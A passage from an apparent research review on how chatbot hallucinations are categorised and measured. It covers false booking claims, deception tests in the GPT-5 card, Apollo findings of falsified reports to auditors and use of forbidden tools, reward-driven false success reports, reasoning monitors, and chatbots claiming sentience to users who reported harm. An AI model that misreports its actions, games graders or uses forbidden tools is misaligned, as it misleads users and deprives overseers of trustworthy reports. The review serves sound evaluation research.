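False claims of knowledge are the hardest to define. Confidently stating a falsehood implies knowledge the speaker lacks, so "Steven Spielberg directed Inception" could count as overclaiming, and the label would then cover most of the other categories. A workable rule would be to apply it only to statements about the system's own knowledge ("I have checked", "I am certain") and to answers the system had no means of finding.

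A general survey of hallucination by Huang and colleagues and the benchmark HaluEval 2.0 also use the word "overclaim", but in an unrelated sense. There it means an exaggerated statement about the world, such as "Every critic considers Inception the best film ever made." A rater would check that sentence against film reviews, not against the system's tools and records. A model could therefore score well on overclaims in this sense and still invent bookings.

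*Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies errors by whether they conflict with the user's input, the model's own earlier statements, or established knowledge of the world. The false booking is hard to place because it need not conflict with the request or with anything the system said before, and no encyclopaedia covers the seats for tonight's showing. The survey treats all unverifiable content as conflicting with facts in order to have a clear standard, though it acknowledges that others disagree. The booking therefore falls into the same category as a wrong answer about the mother of a medieval Portuguese king, even though anyone who can see the cinema's records can verify whether it was made.

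### The same sentence in different deployments

A cinema might give a chatbot a booking tool, a program the chatbot can call to reserve seats. The table shows how three replies would be judged with and without this tool.

| Reply | No booking tool | Tool available but not used | Tool used, customer's card declined | Tool used, booking confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can book tickets for you." | False | True | True | True |
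| "I have booked your tickets." | False | False | False | True |
| "I have no way to book tickets." | True | False | False | False |

The wording stays the same across each row, and the underlying model could too. The last reply shows that a system can also underclaim by denying an ability it has. A customer who believes the denial will go elsewhere unnecessarily.

Whether a chatbot's claim of ability is true depends on its permissions as well as its tools. A chatbot that can search for seats but cannot take payment can truthfully say "I can find you two seats" but not "I can book them." If it acts only when a message arrives, it also cannot keep a promise such as "I will book them tomorrow morning."

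Even a complete log does not always show whether a claim is true. The tool may return a confirmation even though the cinema's system has lost the reservation. The reply "I have booked your tickets" is then faithful to what the model received but factually false. The log is the fairer standard for judging the model, but the customer needs the cinema's records to be right. If the tool returns no answer, the only faithful reply is that the booking may or may not have gone through.

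This is a problem for datasets that contain only conversations. The text occasionally shows that a report is false, as in the *DialFork* example where the assistant reports a booked viewing before the user has chosen a flat, but a false report usually reads exactly like a true one. A detector trained on such text could learn to label every reported booking as false, but it would then mislabel the true reports. To label claims about abilities and actions, researchers need to publish a description of the tools and a log of their use along with the conversation.

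### Answering without knowing

False claims of knowledge are easier to test, because a researcher can ask questions with known answers and let the model decline to answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports the company's safety tests of that model, includes results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the models answered without web access.

o4-mini, a small model from earlier in 2025, answered 24 percent of the questions correctly and 75 percent wrongly. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly. The remainder, about 1 percent for the first model and 52 percent for the second, presumably consists of questions that the models declined. By this measure the two knew about the same amount, and the older one was far more willing to answer without knowing. A benchmark that counted only correct answers would rank it slightly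 higher.

The larger model in the same release, gpt-5-thinking, declined to answer much less often. It answered 55 percent of questions correctly and 40 percent wrongly, which leaves about 5 percent declined. OpenAI also ran AbstentionBench, whose questions are underspecified, ill-posed or impossible to answer. Of the questions that should be declined, gpt-5-thinking declined 53 percent, compared with 44 percent for the earlier model o3.

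A model could avoid every false claim of knowledge by declining every question. Zhang, Li and colleagues therefore list "Sorry, I don't know" as a separate fault, "under-informativeness", when the model could reasonably provide what the user asked for. A test for false claims of knowledge also needs answerable questions, or the system that declines most often will score best.

### Chat histories from people who reported harm

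*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about what chatbots claim in real conversations. The chat histories it analyses come from an unusual group of 19 people who reported psychological harm, or whose families did. They contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and 81 percent of the chats were with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

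Some participants volunteered through an online survey, which the researchers advertised on social media, in public announcements and by word of mouth. Others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit organisation for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, and journalists referred a few. The researchers excluded chat histories without signs of delusional thinking. Because of this selection, the results don't show how often chatbots make such claims to ordinary users. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the claims caused the harm.

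After reading the histories, the team wrote 28 codes, or labels for individual messages. One covers messages in which the chatbot misrepresents its abilities by claiming or implying "capabilities or limits that it actually lacks", such as the ability to perform physical tasks or access private data. The code also covers overstated certainty about things nobody can verify, and practical commitments that the chatbot cannot plausibly keep, such as a promise of confidentiality. It excludes claims too vague to have concrete implications. The codebook's example is a chatbot's announcement that it had received a user's "entire core download" and "anchored" it.

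A second code, for sentience, applies when the chatbot claims or implies that it has feelings or other mental states, or that it is conscious or alive. "I love you" counts, but everyday phrases such as "I understand what you are saying" do not. The codebook also excludes "I stored that in my memory" because it treats this as a technical description. The statement could still be a false claim of ability if the chatbot has no lasting memory.

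Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, applied the codes to all the messages. It read each message and the three before it, then scored from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted. For both of these codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match.

| | Misrepresents its abilities | Misrepresents itself as sentient |
|---|---|---|
| Messages marked | 83,342 | 50,613 |
| Average share of a participant's chatbot messages | 36.7% | 21.2% |
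| Participants with at least five such messages | 19 of 19 | 18 of 19 |
| Agreement among human raters (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.384 | 0.792 |
| Agreement between Gemini and the human majority (Cohen's kappa) | 0.250 | 0.886 |

The paper's abstract gives 21.2 percent as the share of chatbot messages that misrepresent the system as sentient, but the figure is the average of 19 rates, one for each chat history. A history of 125 messages therefore counts as much as one of 121,415. If the chatbots wrote about half of all the messages, the share across all their messages combined would be about 26 percent.

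### Why raters disagreed about abilities

To check the labels, Moore and colleagues sampled 20 messages for each code, half of which Gemini had marked as matches. Three raters from a group of seven research team members judged each message. Across all 560 messages, the kappa was 0.613 among the raters and 0.566 between Gemini and the human majority. Agreement was much lower on the code for abilities, for which the paper reports two sets of figures. Its tables give the values above, while its discussion of limitations gives 0.45 for the humans and 0.08 for Gemini. Both sets indicate poor agreement between Gemini and the raters.

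Gemini marked 14 of the 20 sampled messages as misrepresenting abilities, but a majority of the raters agreed with only five of those labels. If the same proportion held throughout, the average share would fall from 36.7 percent to about 13 percent. Because this correction rests on only 14 messages, sampling error means the true figure could be anywhere from about 6 to 22 percent. Moore and colleagues recommend using the tool only for broad statistics or to select messages for people to review.

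The human majority was sometimes wrong too. In one disputed message, the chatbot tells a user that it feels their feet on the earth and hears what their body is saying. Two of the three raters did not consider this a false claim of ability, but on review the researchers thought it probably was.

Agreement on sentience was much higher, probably because the words of a message usually show whether a chatbot claims to have feelings but seldom show what it can do. The raters saw a few messages and no description of the chatbot's tools. When the team prepared the histories, it also left out entries hidden from the user, typically system, tool and background messages, which might have shown what some of the chatbots had access to. The definition is also hard to apply because it combines physical acts, private data, certainty and promises in a single code.

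The codebook's codes for violence exclude fiction and role-play, but its code for misrepresented abilities does not. The example given for that code is a passage in which the chatbot describes physical intimacy with the user as if it had a body. A user who had asked for an erotic story would know that this had not happened, and a benchmark for creative writing would not count the passage as an error. Moore and colleagues have some reason for caution, though, because one participant began by using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

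The code for sentience also depends on the assumption that these chatbots are not sentient. Raters apply it whenever a chatbot claims sentience, and its name implies that the claim is false. This is a reasonable working assumption, but it cannot be checked against a log, as a claim to have booked a ticket can. "I saw Inception at the cinema" is easier to judge, because a program without a body or a past cannot have gone.

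In some of the histories, such claims misled or confused participants. One participant came to believe that the chatbot was building a special new AI system for them. Another no longer knew what to believe, and complained to the chatbot that it sometimes claimed to have access to "all of it" and sometimes denied it.

False claims about ability and sentience were also among the seven kinds of message most strongly associated with the conversation lasting longer afterwards. The analysis controlled for how far the conversation had progressed, but it cannot separate cause from effect. A chatbot's claim to be conscious may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may prompt such claims. Some evidence supports the second explanation. In the three messages after a user treated the chatbot as a person, it was 2.3 times as likely as usual to misrepresent itself as sentient and 1.3 times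 as likely to misrepresent its abilities.

### Invented actions in developers' tests

A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by controlling what the system can do. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reports that its earlier model o3 sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken, reported tasks as complete when they were not, and made up past experiences. To measure this behaviour, OpenAI gave models tasks with a known obstacle. Some coding tasks required a network connection or hardware that the model did not have. In other tests, the browsing tools were broken, or testers removed the image of a chart before asking the model about it. Testers can check the model's claims against the obstacle, since a model that describes the missing chart cannot have seen it.

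The table gives the percentage of replies that OpenAI classified as deceptive.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47 | 17 |
| Broken browsing tools | 61 | 11 |
| Missing image | 87 | 9 |

These are large improvements, but OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on the same three kinds of task and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. The tests therefore mainly show that the training worked in situations like those it covered. On AbstentionBench, which is less like the training tasks, the gain over o3 was only nine points.

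Failure rates on impossible tasks also do not show how often users encounter invented actions. To estimate how common deception is in ordinary use, OpenAI used a monitor to check the models' written reasoning in a large set of conversations representative of real use. It flagged deception in about 4.8 percent of o3's replies and 2.1 percent of those from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking. These figures combine serious cases with minor ones, such as replies in which the model decided not to cite sources although its instructions required it, often because there was nothing relevant to cite. The share of replies with an invented action must therefore be lower than these figures.

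The monitor had 81 percent precision and 84 percent recall on an internal set of test conversations. If both held in real use, false alarms and missed cases would nearly cancel out, and the true rates would be about 4.6 and 2.0 percent. But as with the detector in *HalluPeer*, precision falls if the behaviour is rarer in real use than in the test set, and the true rates would then be lower.

Both models date from 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems.

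The GPT-5 card reports hallucination separately from deception. To measure hallucination, OpenAI used a model with web access to check replies for factual errors, and the rate for gpt-5-thinking was 65 percent lower than for o3. A web search cannot show whether a model ran the tests it claims to have run, so a false claim of that kind would probably count only toward OpenAI's deception rate. The ASAPP scheme would classify the same reply as a hallucination.

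### Hallucination or deception

OpenAI defines deception as a reply to the user that "misrepresents its internal reasoning or the actions it took". The definition does not mention intent. In the same part of the card, OpenAI writes that earlier models would "hallucinate" information when a tool was unreliable, so it uses both words for much the same behaviour. A few months later, OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) treats hallucination and dishonesty as separate faults.

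A false report of a booking is a hallucination, whatever produced it. It is also deceptive, in the ordinary sense, if the system had the information that the report was false and made it anyway. Researchers can use the log to establish that the report is false, but to establish deception they need evidence about how the system produced it.

The model's input is one source of evidence about whether a false claim was deceptive. If the booking tool returned a false confirmation, the mistake was honest. If it returned an error message, the model had the correct information but could have overlooked or misread it. The input is therefore stronger evidence against deception than for it.

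The model's written reasoning may show whether a reply was deception or hallucination. In the missing-image test, a model might write in its reasoning that no chart is attached and then describe one to the user, which is a clear case of deception. If its reasoning instead discussed the bars and axes as though they were there, "hallucination" would be the better word. A single percentage of deceptive replies does not separate these cases.

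In an evaluation added to the GPT-5 card in April 2026, monitors that could read a model's reasoning were substantially more informative than monitors limited to its actions and final replies. The method depends on the reasoning being a reasonably accurate and complete record. OpenAI notes that the same problems may exist in models without readable reasoning, where they are much harder to study.

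A researcher can also change the model's incentives. The evaluation company Apollo Research tested GPT-5 before its release, and its *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the model would submit falsified measurements to auditors to avoid regulatory violations and would break explicit promises not to use forbidden tools. It did such things less often than o3, and the goals in its standing instructions significantly influenced its behavior. If false reports become more common when they serve a goal, random error is a poor explanation for them. This is the best evidence of the four for a purpose behind the falsehood. However, the scenarios were built to create a conflict, so the results do not show that an ordinary false booking has a similar cause.

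The remaining approach is to ask the model afterwards. In the confessions experiment, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to report when it had broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article about the experiment, gives the combined results of five hallucination tests:

| | Admitted a hallucination | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
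| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The four figures add up to 95.3 percent, so any calculation from them is approximate. The model reported hallucinating in about 93 percent of the cases where it had, but also in about 21 percent of the cases where it had not.

An admission shows that the model could recognise the error when prompted to look for it, but not that it recognised the error while writing the original reply. It may have noticed the mistake only on a second look. A failure to confess is equally ambiguous because, according to the article, models will not confess to behaviour that they do not know is wrong. The 2.9 percent could therefore include both concealed and unnoticed errors.

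One explanation, based on training, fits neither word well. OpenAI suggests that models may learn to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, because a reply that wrongly claims success can still earn a high reward. A model trained this way could develop a habit of reporting success and continue it in conversations with no grader. Developers would have good reason to call this tendency deceptive, even if nothing in a particular conversation showed that the model had registered the failure.

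In the ticket example, the repair depends on the cause. If the tool sent a false confirmation, an engineer has to fix the tool. If the model had no booking tool, clearer instructions about its abilities may be enough. If the model received an error message and reported success, the developer has to change how the model is trained or have the software block any confirmation that lacks a booking number. A rater who sees only the sentence "I have booked your tickets" cannot tell these cases apart, so they should not have to choose between "hallucination" and "deception".

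## Schemes for general assistants and long conversations

A rater can check a claim like "I have booked your tickets" against the right log, but most requests to a general assistant come without a log, a set of triples or a Wikipedia passage. People ask for a proof, a recipe or a visa rule, and the rater must choose a reference before judging the answer. Schemes for general assistants therefore tend to sort errors by which reference the reply fails to match, and less by whether a name, an attribute or a relation is wrong.

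### What a reply conflicts with

*Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* uses the simplest of these schemes, classifying hallucinations by whether they conflict with the user's input, the earlier conversation or the facts. If a user asks for a one-sentence plot summary of *Inception* and the assistant gives a cast list, the reply is input-conflicting. If the assistant dates the film first to 2010 and later to 2012, the second reply is context-conflicting. Naming Steven Spielberg as the director is fact-conflicting.

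The categories overlap, because the second date in the context example is also false. The scheme also covers replies that contain no false statements, since every name in the cast list may be right.

### A test on real transcripts

*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* applies the three labels to a dataset called AuthenHallu. Its 400 dialogues come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations that people had with language models between April and August 2023. The replies were written by 25 models that are now old.

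The researchers kept only English dialogues with exactly two user messages and two replies. They removed unsafe content and very short or long messages, then grouped the remaining dialogues by topic. They dropped the groups about writing stories or code, which are hard to judge objectively. From the 25,600 dialogues left, they sampled each group in proportion to its size, taking the dialogues closest to its centre. The sample therefore represents typical questions on common topics better than unusual requests.

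Annotators found errors in 251 of the 800 replies, or 31.4 percent, and in 163 of the 400 dialogues. They gave each faulty reply one label:

| Conflict with | Replies | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 157 | 62.5% |
| The user's input | 85 | 33.9% |
| The context | 9 | 3.6% |

The small number of context conflicts is partly because the chosen dialogues are short. The first reply in a dialogue has no earlier reply to contradict, and the second has only one. The dataset also can't include errors that appear only in long conversations, such as a thirtieth reply that contradicts the third.

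At least one of the few context conflicts occurs within a single reply rather than between replies. In this published example, a user asks for the price of a bat that costs 20 cents less than a ball. The assistant sets up the right equation and then simplifies it into one that isn't equivalent, which the annotators called a context conflict.

Another example shows how much the single label depends on the rater. A user asks whether an object falling from 100 metres hits the ground with the same energy that an object gains when lifted to that height. The assistant gives the same formula for both energies but concludes that they differ. The annotators labelled the reply fact-conflicting, although it contradicts itself as plainly as the answer about the bat.

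A reply can be labelled an input-conflicting hallucination even if everything in it is true. One user asked how to make amphetamines, and the model described what amphetamine is and why people abuse it. The annotators applied the label because the reply does not answer the question, but a safety researcher might mark the same reply as good behaviour.

Three annotators labelled the first 200 dialogues independently and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.591 on whether a reply contained a hallucination. One of them labelled the other 200 alone. The researchers report no agreement figure for the three categories, so the total of 251 is better supported than the breakdown by category.

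Language models also had trouble with the categories. The researchers gave six models the faulty replies and asked them to name the type of conflict. On fact conflicts, a program that always answered "fact" would score an F1 of 77 out of 100, and only Gemma 3 27B did better, with 79. It scored zero on context conflicts, though there were only nine of these, too few to show much.

*HaluEval-Wild* (2025) is another benchmark based on real conversations. The AuthenHallu researchers note that it was not designed specifically to test detectors. AuthenHallu supplies fixed replies with human labels, so researchers can use it to check whether a detector's judgments about the errors of 2023 models match those labels. To learn how often a newer model hallucinates, researchers would have to collect and judge new replies to the same questions.

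### Five categories for longer dialogues

*DiaHalu* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used longer conversations, of six to ten rounds each, between two copies of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) or GPT-4. In conversations about factual topics and practical tasks, one copy played the user, and people rewrote any of its lines that did not sound human. The other conversations were casual chat between two invented characters and joint work on mathematics problems.

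The scheme has five categories:

- **Non-factual:** the reply does not agree with the facts about the world.
- **Incoherence:** the reply conflicts with the input, the earlier conversation or itself.
- **Irrelevance:** the reply brings in something unrelated to the topic.
- **Overreliance:** the model trusts the conversation too much and answers something unanswerable. An example would be naming the award that Spielberg won for directing *Inception*.
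- **Reasoning error:** any error in a mathematics conversation.

The incoherence category merges two of the three conflict categories, and the overreliance category separates out errors that begin with a false assumption by the user. The last category, reasoning error, depends on the kind of conversation, so Chen and colleagues' finding that almost all hallucinations in the mathematics dialogues were reasoning errors largely restates their definition.

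Specialists in linguistics and language processing labelled all 1,103 dialogues and found hallucinations in 43 percent of them. The rate was 50 percent for mathematics, 46 percent for factual topics, 38 percent for casual chat and 36 percent for practical tasks. A dialogue counts towards these rates even if only one reply in seven contains a hallucination. In AuthenHallu, whose dialogues have only two exchanges, the share of dialogues with hallucinations is 40.8 percent.

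The annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.88, far higher than AuthenHallu's 0.591. Before the main round, they labelled samples and agreed with outside experts on how to apply each category. They also discussed and corrected inconsistent labels before the statistical analysis. If the researchers calculated kappa after those corrections, it measures agreement after discussion, and independent raters would probably agree less.

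Models from 2023 and 2024 did poorly at detecting hallucinations in these dialogues. GPT-4 caught 38 percent of the dialogues that contained hallucinations, and ChatGPT caught 3 percent, even though it had written most of the material. GPT-4's F1 score for identifying the exact type of hallucination was 56 for reasoning errors and 29 for non-factual statements, but only about 5 for irrelevance and overreliance.

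### Eleven categories for many tasks

*HAD*, released as a preprint in 2025 and published in July 2026, has the most detailed scheme in this group. The scheme covers dialogue and other tasks such as summarisation, question answering, mathematics and writing poems. Of its eleven categories, the first seven concern faithfulness and the last four concern factuality.

| Group | Category | The reply |
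|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Task type inconsistency | Performs a different task from the one requested |
| Instruction | Task requirement inconsistency | Breaks a requirement on format, length, subject or tone |
| Input | Contradiction with input | Contradicts the supplied material |
| Input | Baseless information | Adds unsupported content in a task that requires keeping to the material |
| Input | Information omission | Leaves out details that the task requires |
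| Internal | Contradiction within output | Contradicts itself or reasons badly |
| Internal | Structural incoherence | Is repetitive or disjointed |
| Fact contradiction | Factual recall error | States a single fact wrongly |
| Fact contradiction | Factual inference error | Confuses or misinterprets facts, such as two people or the order of events |
| Fact fabrication | Fabricated entity | Invents a person, object or concept |
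| Fact fabrication | Fictional attribution | Invents an unverifiable claim or quotation about a real entity |

Two of the categories, omission and repetition, cover faults that other researchers would hardly call hallucinations. An omission adds no content to the reply, and a repetitive reply can be true and fully supported. By the scheme's definition, whether information is baseless depends on the task. "Inception won four Academy Awards" is baseless if the assistant has to stay within three triples, but acceptable if the user wants to learn about the film.

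GPT-4o planted the errors in the dataset and also checked them. For the test set, the researchers drew 1,240 samples, 20 for each combination of task and error type, and two annotators checked each one. Only 66 percent met the criteria. The annotators repaired others by hand to reach 1,124 hallucinated samples, so they must have rewritten about 300. Their raw agreement was 81 percent, and the study reports no kappa. The preprint of *HAD* describes the annotators as the authors, while the published version mentions two volunteers familiar with language models.

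The roughly 90,000 errors planted for training went through only the automatic check. If they resembled the test samples, about a third would fail a human check because the error is of another type or the text does not meet some other criterion. A detector trained on them learns how GPT-4o applies the eleven definitions, which often differs from how the annotators apply them.

### Where names, attributes and relations go

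None of these schemes has a category for entity swaps, attribute additions or relation changes. The table applies the schemes' definitions to five errors in open conversation, where the assistant is not given facts to draw on.

| Error | Conflict scheme | DiaHalu | HAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Steven Spielberg directed Inception." (entity swap) | Fact | Non-factual | Factual recall error |
| "Inception won nine Academy Awards." (false attribute) | Fact | Non-factual | Factual recall error |
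| "Leonardo DiCaprio directed Christopher Nolan in Inception." (relation change) | Fact | Non-factual | Factual inference error |
| The assistant invents a novel and calls it the source of the film. (new entity) | Fact | Non-factual | Fabricated entity |
| The assistant invents a remark by Nolan about the film. (added attribute) | Fact | Non-factual | Fictional attribution |

The first two schemes give every row the same label, so a count of fact conflicts cannot show whether chatbots get names or attributes wrong more often. This was the main disagreement between the GPT-2 studies and ASAPP's GPT-4 study. Researchers would have to relabel the 157 fact-conflicting replies in AuthenHallu to settle it.

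HAD divides these errors further, but mainly by whether the content is wrong or invented. Spielberg is a real director, so naming him is the same kind of error as giving the wrong number of awards. It is also unclear where the relation change belongs, because a rater could treat "who directed Inception" as a single fact that the model recalled wrongly. HAD attributes recall errors to the model failing to access the right knowledge, which a rater cannot observe in the text.

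The labels change if the user supplies the three triples about the film. The Spielberg reply then conflicts with both the input and the facts, and HAD has a label for each, "contradiction with input" and "factual recall error". The same false sentence may therefore have different labels in a dataset that mixes open questions with supplied texts.

### Checking an assistant against its own citations

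If the user supplies no source, a researcher can ask the assistant to name one. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, assembled 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from an existing set, while GPT-5-mini wrote the research questions from paper abstracts and the medical ones from published guidelines. During the test, another model plays the user, reading the conversation and asking two follow-up questions. The assistant's claims are judged by the sources it cites, except in programming, where citations are rarely available.

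The judging system, based on GPT-5-mini, splits each reply into individual claims, searches the web and reads the cited documents in full, including PDFs. It then checks whether the cited work exists with the right details (reference grounding) and whether the work supports the claim (content grounding). A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either test. In one example, the assistant cites the SimpleQA paper correctly but describes the benchmark's questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge, although their answers must not change over time.

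For programming, the judge reads the whole reply and looks for packages that do not exist, imports that fail, and calls that use invented functions or arguments. One such error makes the whole reply count as hallucinated.

The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had an average hallucination rate of 30.2 percent, compared with 60.0 percent without search. GPT-5.2-thinking had a rate of 38.2 percent with search and 53.8 percent without. Anthropic and OpenAI, respectively, released these models in late 2025. No scores for newer models appear to be available, so these figures describe systems about a year old.

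Each average combines three rates measured per claim with one measured per programming reply. These rates are not directly comparable, since a long program offers many chances for a mistake. On programming, search cut GPT-5.2-thinking's rate from 32.2 to 15.8 percent, but Opus 4.5's rate rose slightly with search, from 25.7 to 29.0 percent.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately. All figures in the table are percentages.

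| Configuration | Faulty reference | Unsupported content | Either | Sound references that do not support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1 | 73.8 | 75.3 | 66 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 49 |
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 | 84.0 | 74 |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 29.5 | 29.6 | 24 |

The last column is calculated from the others. With search, 29.6 percent of Opus 4.5's claims failed at least one test and 7.0 percent had a faulty reference, so 22.6 percent cited a sound reference that did not support the claim. That is 24 percent of the claims with sound references.

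Search nearly eliminated faulty references for both models, but it reduced unsupported content far more for Opus 4.5 than for GPT. Fan and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources explains the difference. Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopaedic pages, while GPT cited more research papers, many of them PDFs that it could not open from a search result. A model that has seen only a paper's title and summary can cite the paper correctly and still guess at its findings.

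This split is closer to the older distinction between names and attributes than any of the conflict categories are. A non-existent paper is an invented entity, and a false statement about a real paper is an added attribute. The programming results were similar, with calls to invented functions or arguments more common than non-existent packages. Fan and colleagues propose that models learn the names of papers and functions better than the details because the names appear often on the web, while the details appear mostly in the full text.

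The rates are also high because a true claim with a wrong citation counts as a hallucination, and because the questions cover specialised material. Without search, the models had to cite sources from memory, which few users would ask for if search were available.

Fan and colleagues tested their judge on more than 120 claims from ten replies to research questions. Its verdicts matched the consensus of two postgraduate students on 97 percent of references and 88 percent of content decisions. The 12 percent disagreement on content is large compared with a measured rate of 30 percent, although false alarms and missed errors may partly cancel out.

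In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, the models did better on invented papers and artworks than on obscure real ones, because they often declined to answer about the invented items but guessed about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training text contains just enough about an obscure item to make a guess worthwhile. A test for false claims of knowledge that uses only invented items could therefore make a model look more careful than it is.

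HalluHard also leaves out errors that other schemes include. It classifies "1 + 1 = 3" as bad reasoning, not hallucination. Its definition would exclude much of what AuthenHallu and DiaHalu count. Questions about mathematics and numbers had one of the two highest hallucination rates in AuthenHallu, 60 percent, and mathematics dialogues had the highest rate in DiaHalu.

### Errors that carry over from earlier turns

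Chen and colleagues tested whether one hallucination leads to another, an effect known as snowballing. In the DiaHalu dialogues that contained hallucinations, they checked whether each round had an error and whether any earlier round did. The most common pattern was an error in both the current round and an earlier one, and this pattern became more common as the conversations went on.

The rise is weak evidence of snowballing. The longer a faulty conversation lasts, the more likely it is to already contain an error, so the combination of an earlier error and a new one would become more common even if the chance of an error in each round stayed the same. The high level is more informative, because it means more than half of the rounds after an error contained another one. But a difficult mathematics problem could cause mistakes in every round without any of them causing the next.

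HalluHard has more direct evidence of repeated errors, because a judge can recognise a repeated citation. Between 3 and 20 percent of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared later in the conversation. Hallucination rates rose over the three turns in the domains with citations. In programming they fell, apparently because users' requests narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

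Many real conversations are much longer than three turns. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 model configurations on 209 Chinese tasks of 12 to 76 turns. In one task, the user mentions owning a cat and more than 40 turns later asks for flowers that are easy to keep at home. Lilies are poisonous to cats, so a reply that recommends them fails. In another, the user changes a price several times and then restores the original, and the assistant has to report the current price.

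The strongest configuration, GPT-5.5, met every requirement in only 41.1 percent of its replies. Ye and colleagues treat these errors as failures to remember and update the state of the conversation, not as hallucinations. They reviewed 1,354 problem conversations from a large Chinese chatbot, assigned 47.5 percent to six types of such failures, and put hallucinations among the remaining problems.

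Under the conflict scheme, many of the same replies would count as hallucinations. An assistant that quotes a price the user has since changed contradicts the conversation, and one that recommends lilies ignores what the user said. AuthenHallu's nine context conflicts therefore give little idea of how common such errors are in long conversations. The Chinese audit does not provide a rate for ordinary use either, because it sampled conversations that were already likely to be faulty.

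### Departures from a procedure

*DialFork* (October 2026) extends the term "hallucination" further. Burdisso and colleagues inserted departures from a set procedure and call them "procedural hallucinations", even when every sentence is true.

They describe a procedure as a set of stages, the actions available to the assistant, a rule for choosing the next stage, and a goal. Each of their four types of hallucination changes a different one of these parts. The examples come from a conversation in which the user, Mark, wants to view a particular flat.

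| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow identity corruption | The assistant follows a valid procedure for another task | It starts a search for flats and asks about Mark's budget |
| Step selection policy corruption | It skips, repeats or reorders steps | It announces that the viewing is booked before asking which flat |
| Goal replacement | It pursues a different goal | It asks whether Mark would like to try co-living instead |
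| Conflicting system constraints | A second goal interferes with the first | It asks Mark to confirm his name, which he has just given |

Only the second example contains a false statement. The fourth is barely an error, since many businesses would want their assistant to confirm a name.

The procedures come from STAR, a collection of human role-play dialogues with an explicit workflow for each of its 24 tasks. The 30 people who checked the dataset judged 428 conversations from five of these tasks. They first rated how well the assistant followed the steps, from 0 to 100, without knowing whether a conversation had been altered. Unaltered conversations averaged 94. For the first three types, conversations altered from the start averaged 14, and those altered near the end averaged 58. Burdisso and colleagues left the fourth type out of this comparison because it keeps the whole procedure and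 only adds a competing aim.

The volunteers read the hidden instruction only after that, and they confirmed its effect in 91 percent of altered conversations. The researchers also showed them "foils", descriptions of instructions that no one had given, to test whether they would agree with whatever they read. The volunteers confirmed only 8 percent of the foils in unaltered conversations.

The gap is good evidence that the planted behaviour is visible in the text. It does not show that people regard the behaviour as hallucination, because no one asked them. As with any planted dataset, it also does not show how often models make such errors on their own.

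Finding where a conversation departs from a procedure is difficult without knowing the procedure. Burdisso and colleagues asked five language models to read complete conversations and identify the turn where each conversation went wrong. The models flagged between 72 and 83 percent of the altered conversations. When also given the written procedure, they flagged 93 to 97 percent and located the error much more accurately. But they also raised more false alarms. The worst model wrongly flagged 82 percent of unaltered conversations, up from 20 percent.

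### Procedure and instruction-following

The practical argument for the wider term is that it covers failures that serve customers badly but that a fact-checker would miss, such as an assistant skipping a security check or drifting into selling something else. The new category also resembles older ones, since a rater still compares the conversation with a reference, although the reference is now a procedure instead of a text. Companies already have such procedures, so they can define the reference more exactly than "the facts".

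The main objection is that a procedure is a different kind of reference because it gives instructions rather than facts. A reply can contradict or add to the facts in a passage about *Inception*, but an assistant that skips a step in a procedure disobeys it without asserting anything false. This is usually called a failure to follow instructions. Burdisso and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had studied how well systems follow procedures before DialFork, and that earlier work did not need the word "hallucination".

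Schemes before DialFork had already counted some failures to follow instructions as hallucinations. HAD does this with replies of the wrong length, and AuthenHallu does much the same with replies that miss the question. Fan and colleagues instead separate the two. They argue that even the classic test, whether a reply stays within a supplied text, partly measures whether a model can obey the instruction to use only that text. On their view, a model that adds a true fact about the Academy Awards may have ignored an instruction without being any more prone to invent things.

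That argument goes too far for dialogue systems with supplied facts, because an unsupported addition still makes a claim that the user may believe. The argument is much stronger for skipped steps and changes of goal, where there may be no such claim. The types in DialFork are worth measuring, but adding them to a hallucination rate would make the rate harder to interpret, because an increase could come from an assistant inventing bookings or from it confirming names twice.

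It is clearer to record the two faults separately and allow one reply to have both. "Your viewing is booked", said before the user has chosen a flat, breaks the procedure and reports an action that cannot have taken place. The question about co-living only breaks the procedure. An engineer could correct the question by controlling the order of steps, while the booking claim would also need a check against the booking record.

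## How the choice of categories changes a benchmark score

Which system looks best can depend on whether two faults share a label or get separate ones. The 2022 audit of Wizard of Wikipedia is a clear example because Dziri and colleagues had the same two linguists label replies from three trained models and from human writers.

GPT-2 received the supplied text and the conversation as one continuous input. DoHA, an extension of the language model BART, processed the two separately. CTRL was a version of GPT-2 with control codes that steered it towards objective statements supported by the text. The linguists labelled 200 replies from each source. The first three rows of the table give their labels as percentages of replies, and the last two rows are sums of those percentages.

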